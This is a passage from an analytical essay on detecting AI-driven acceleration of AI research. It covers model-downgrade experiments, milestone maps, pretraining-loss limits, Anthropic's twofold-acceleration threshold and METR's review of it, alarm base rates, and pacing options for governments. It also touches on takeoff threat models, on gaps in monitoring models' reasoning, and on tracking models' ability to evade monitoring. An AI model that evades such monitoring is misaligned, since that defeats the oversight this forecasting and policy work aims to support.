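A company could measure how much AI contributes to its research by moving randomly chosen teams back to a model five ECI points weaker. This would be better evidence than asking staff how much AI helps them. The teams' research effort should fall by about 35% if each point adds 9%, as reports from Anthropic's engineers imply, and by 50% if each point adds 15%, the level at which the loop sustains itself.

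Several things could spoil these inferences:

- A chip outage removes computing power but not staff, so it reveals only part of q.
- Delaying a large training run frees chips for experiments, which may speed up other research.
- Staff who expect a shock can prepare for it, and work that piles up during an outage can cause a burst of output afterwards.
- A model withdrawn from sale may remain in use inside the company, in which case research experiences no shock at all.
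- Teams that lose a model may postpone the tasks that most need it, or borrow results from teams that still have it.

A company can limit the last problem by choosing whole departments at random, but only an accidental shock shows how the organisation copes without preparation.

### Milestones and evidence about the mechanism

Experts can also watch for milestones. They list developments that might lead to a transformative advance and map which ones make others possible. The most useful milestones to watch are those on which many later developments depend. Proponents call these canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air. They have drawn example maps for harm from language models and for progress towards highly capable general AI.

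An expert-drawn map of milestones doesn't require a long data record, so it can cover a transition that has never happened. But it will leave out any milestone the experts overlook. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody knows what took human intelligence past its threshold, the map may lack the crucial milestone.

A takeoff driven by software alone should show three more specific signs. Efficiency should double in less and less time, even if staff and chips grow no faster. Discoveries from small experiments should work at large scale, and good ideas should not be running out. The first sign is the most useful because a company could test it directly with its monthly yardstick and logs.

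Some people doubt that any of this would settle the matter. AI might gain an ability that people can't scale up, such as designing good systems with far fewer experiments, and then returns measured beforehand would be of little use for predicting what followed. Even if one level of capability does not set off a takeoff, the next one might.

### Limits based on loss

OpenAI proposes using pretraining loss to decide when to stop training. Developers would agree on a limit and not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for example by finding a replacement for the current method of checking a model's written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though Pachocki does not know what they will be. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's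 response that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

A shared limit also requires companies to measure loss in the same unit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this if every company used the same test text.

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises three larger problems that Kaplan sees with a limit on loss. First, loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. o3 had a higher loss than GPT-4.5 but scored 149 on Anthropic's capability measure, against 137, so a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. Second, companies could make their loss look worse, at almost no cost, without weakening the model. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement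 learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unwanted behaviour. Kaplan would also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that companies could cheat on a limit on pre-training loss. For example, a model that never learned to use the letter Z would have a poor loss but could still be extremely capable. They still think a loss limit would do some good, especially alongside other measures. Loss is probably more useful for tracking one company's progress, where the text and tokens can stay the same, than as the only limit for all companies.

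### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

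Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic later said in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

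The data can't settle such a close case. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true factor is above two. Other assumptions about task difficulty give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow just before late 2025, which makes the later increase look larger. This could matter a great deal, because the threshold refers to the *fastest* earlier rate.

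The evidence on the cause is also weak. Cotra estimates that AI would now have to speed up researchers' work about tenfold to double the pace of progress. Staff estimate about twelvefold, but their figure comes from informal emoji polls. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

Cotra's reading fits the rule's wording better. The rule uses the words "expect" and "plausibly", so it does not require proof, and METR judged that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. If the rule had required a clear measurement above two, it would not yet have been met. Anthropic could avoid similar disputes by specifying the data, the baseline period and the required probability in advance.

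A doubling is also an imperfect sign of runaway growth. In the research-loop example where AI's contribution s rises by 0.1 a year, growth doubles about 15 months before the loop passes its threshold, while the acceleration test gives an alarm only at the threshold. But if s stopped rising when rs was 0.6, growth would still more than double and then level off, so an alarm triggered by a doubling would be false.

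### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a transition has a 5% chance of happening in a given year. A signal catches 70% of transitions but also gives an alarm in 20% of quiet years. In 1,000 such years there would be 50 transitions, 35 of them with an alarm, and 950 quiet years, 190 of them with an alarm. An alarm would therefore be right in 35 cases out of 225:

0.05 × 0.70 / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.16

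An alarm triples the probability of a transition to 16%, but a transition remains unlikely. Without an alarm, the probability falls to about 2%. It would be the prosecutor's fallacy to confuse the 70% chance of an alarm given a transition with the 16% chance of a transition given an alarm.

If a second signal with the same error rates also gave an alarm, the chance would rise to 39%, but only if the two signals' errors were independent. Errors in signals drawn from the ECI and time horizons would not be independent, because the two measures overlap.

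The error rates would also be uncertain. If a signal had given two false alarms in ten quiet years, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and the chance of a transition after an alarm could be anywhere from 6% to 60%. Researchers can narrow this range for small networks by training more of them, but they can't do the same for the world economy.

A 16% chance of a transition can still justify acting. A response is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of a transition multiplied by the harm the response would prevent. A response that costs 10% of that harm is worth taking after an alarm but not in a year without one. One that costs 1% is worth taking every year, and one that costs 30% is not worth taking even after this alarm. The alarm changes the decision only for responses that cost between about 2% and 16% of the harm they would prevent.

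Anyone who thinks a transition could be catastrophic may support costly precautions even without a warning signal. For smaller harms, it makes sense to start with easily reversed steps, such as more frequent testing, because more than five in six alarms would be false.

### How much notice a response needs

An alarm is useful only if there is enough time left to collect the data, decide what to do and do it. METR took 16 weeks from the date it had assessed to publish its view that Anthropic's July models might have crossed the threshold. Reports every two weeks could shorten that delay considerably.

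The time available to respond depends on the pace of progress. OpenAI's loss would take about 11 months to fall from 0.70 to 0.68 at the rate before February 2026, but about seven weeks at the rate since then. A response that needs six months of preparation would have been possible under the old trend but would come too late under the new one.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that the US government could impose a temporary pause with almost no preparation, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Their other options would allow some research to continue but take longer to set up:

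- Companies would have to devote perhaps 70% of their computing power to customers and 25% to safety research that they publish. Auditors would need extensive access to check this.
- Companies could use a model for AI research only after a delay, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. Regulators would need to know which models their staff and agents were using.
- Independent assessors would enforce a maximum level of risk. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best option if done well, but also expect it to need more preparation and to be hard to do competently.

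Governments could train auditors and install logging systems before any alarm, because both cost far less than slowing research. They would then need only weeks of notice instead of months, and could choose a more precise response than a complete pause.
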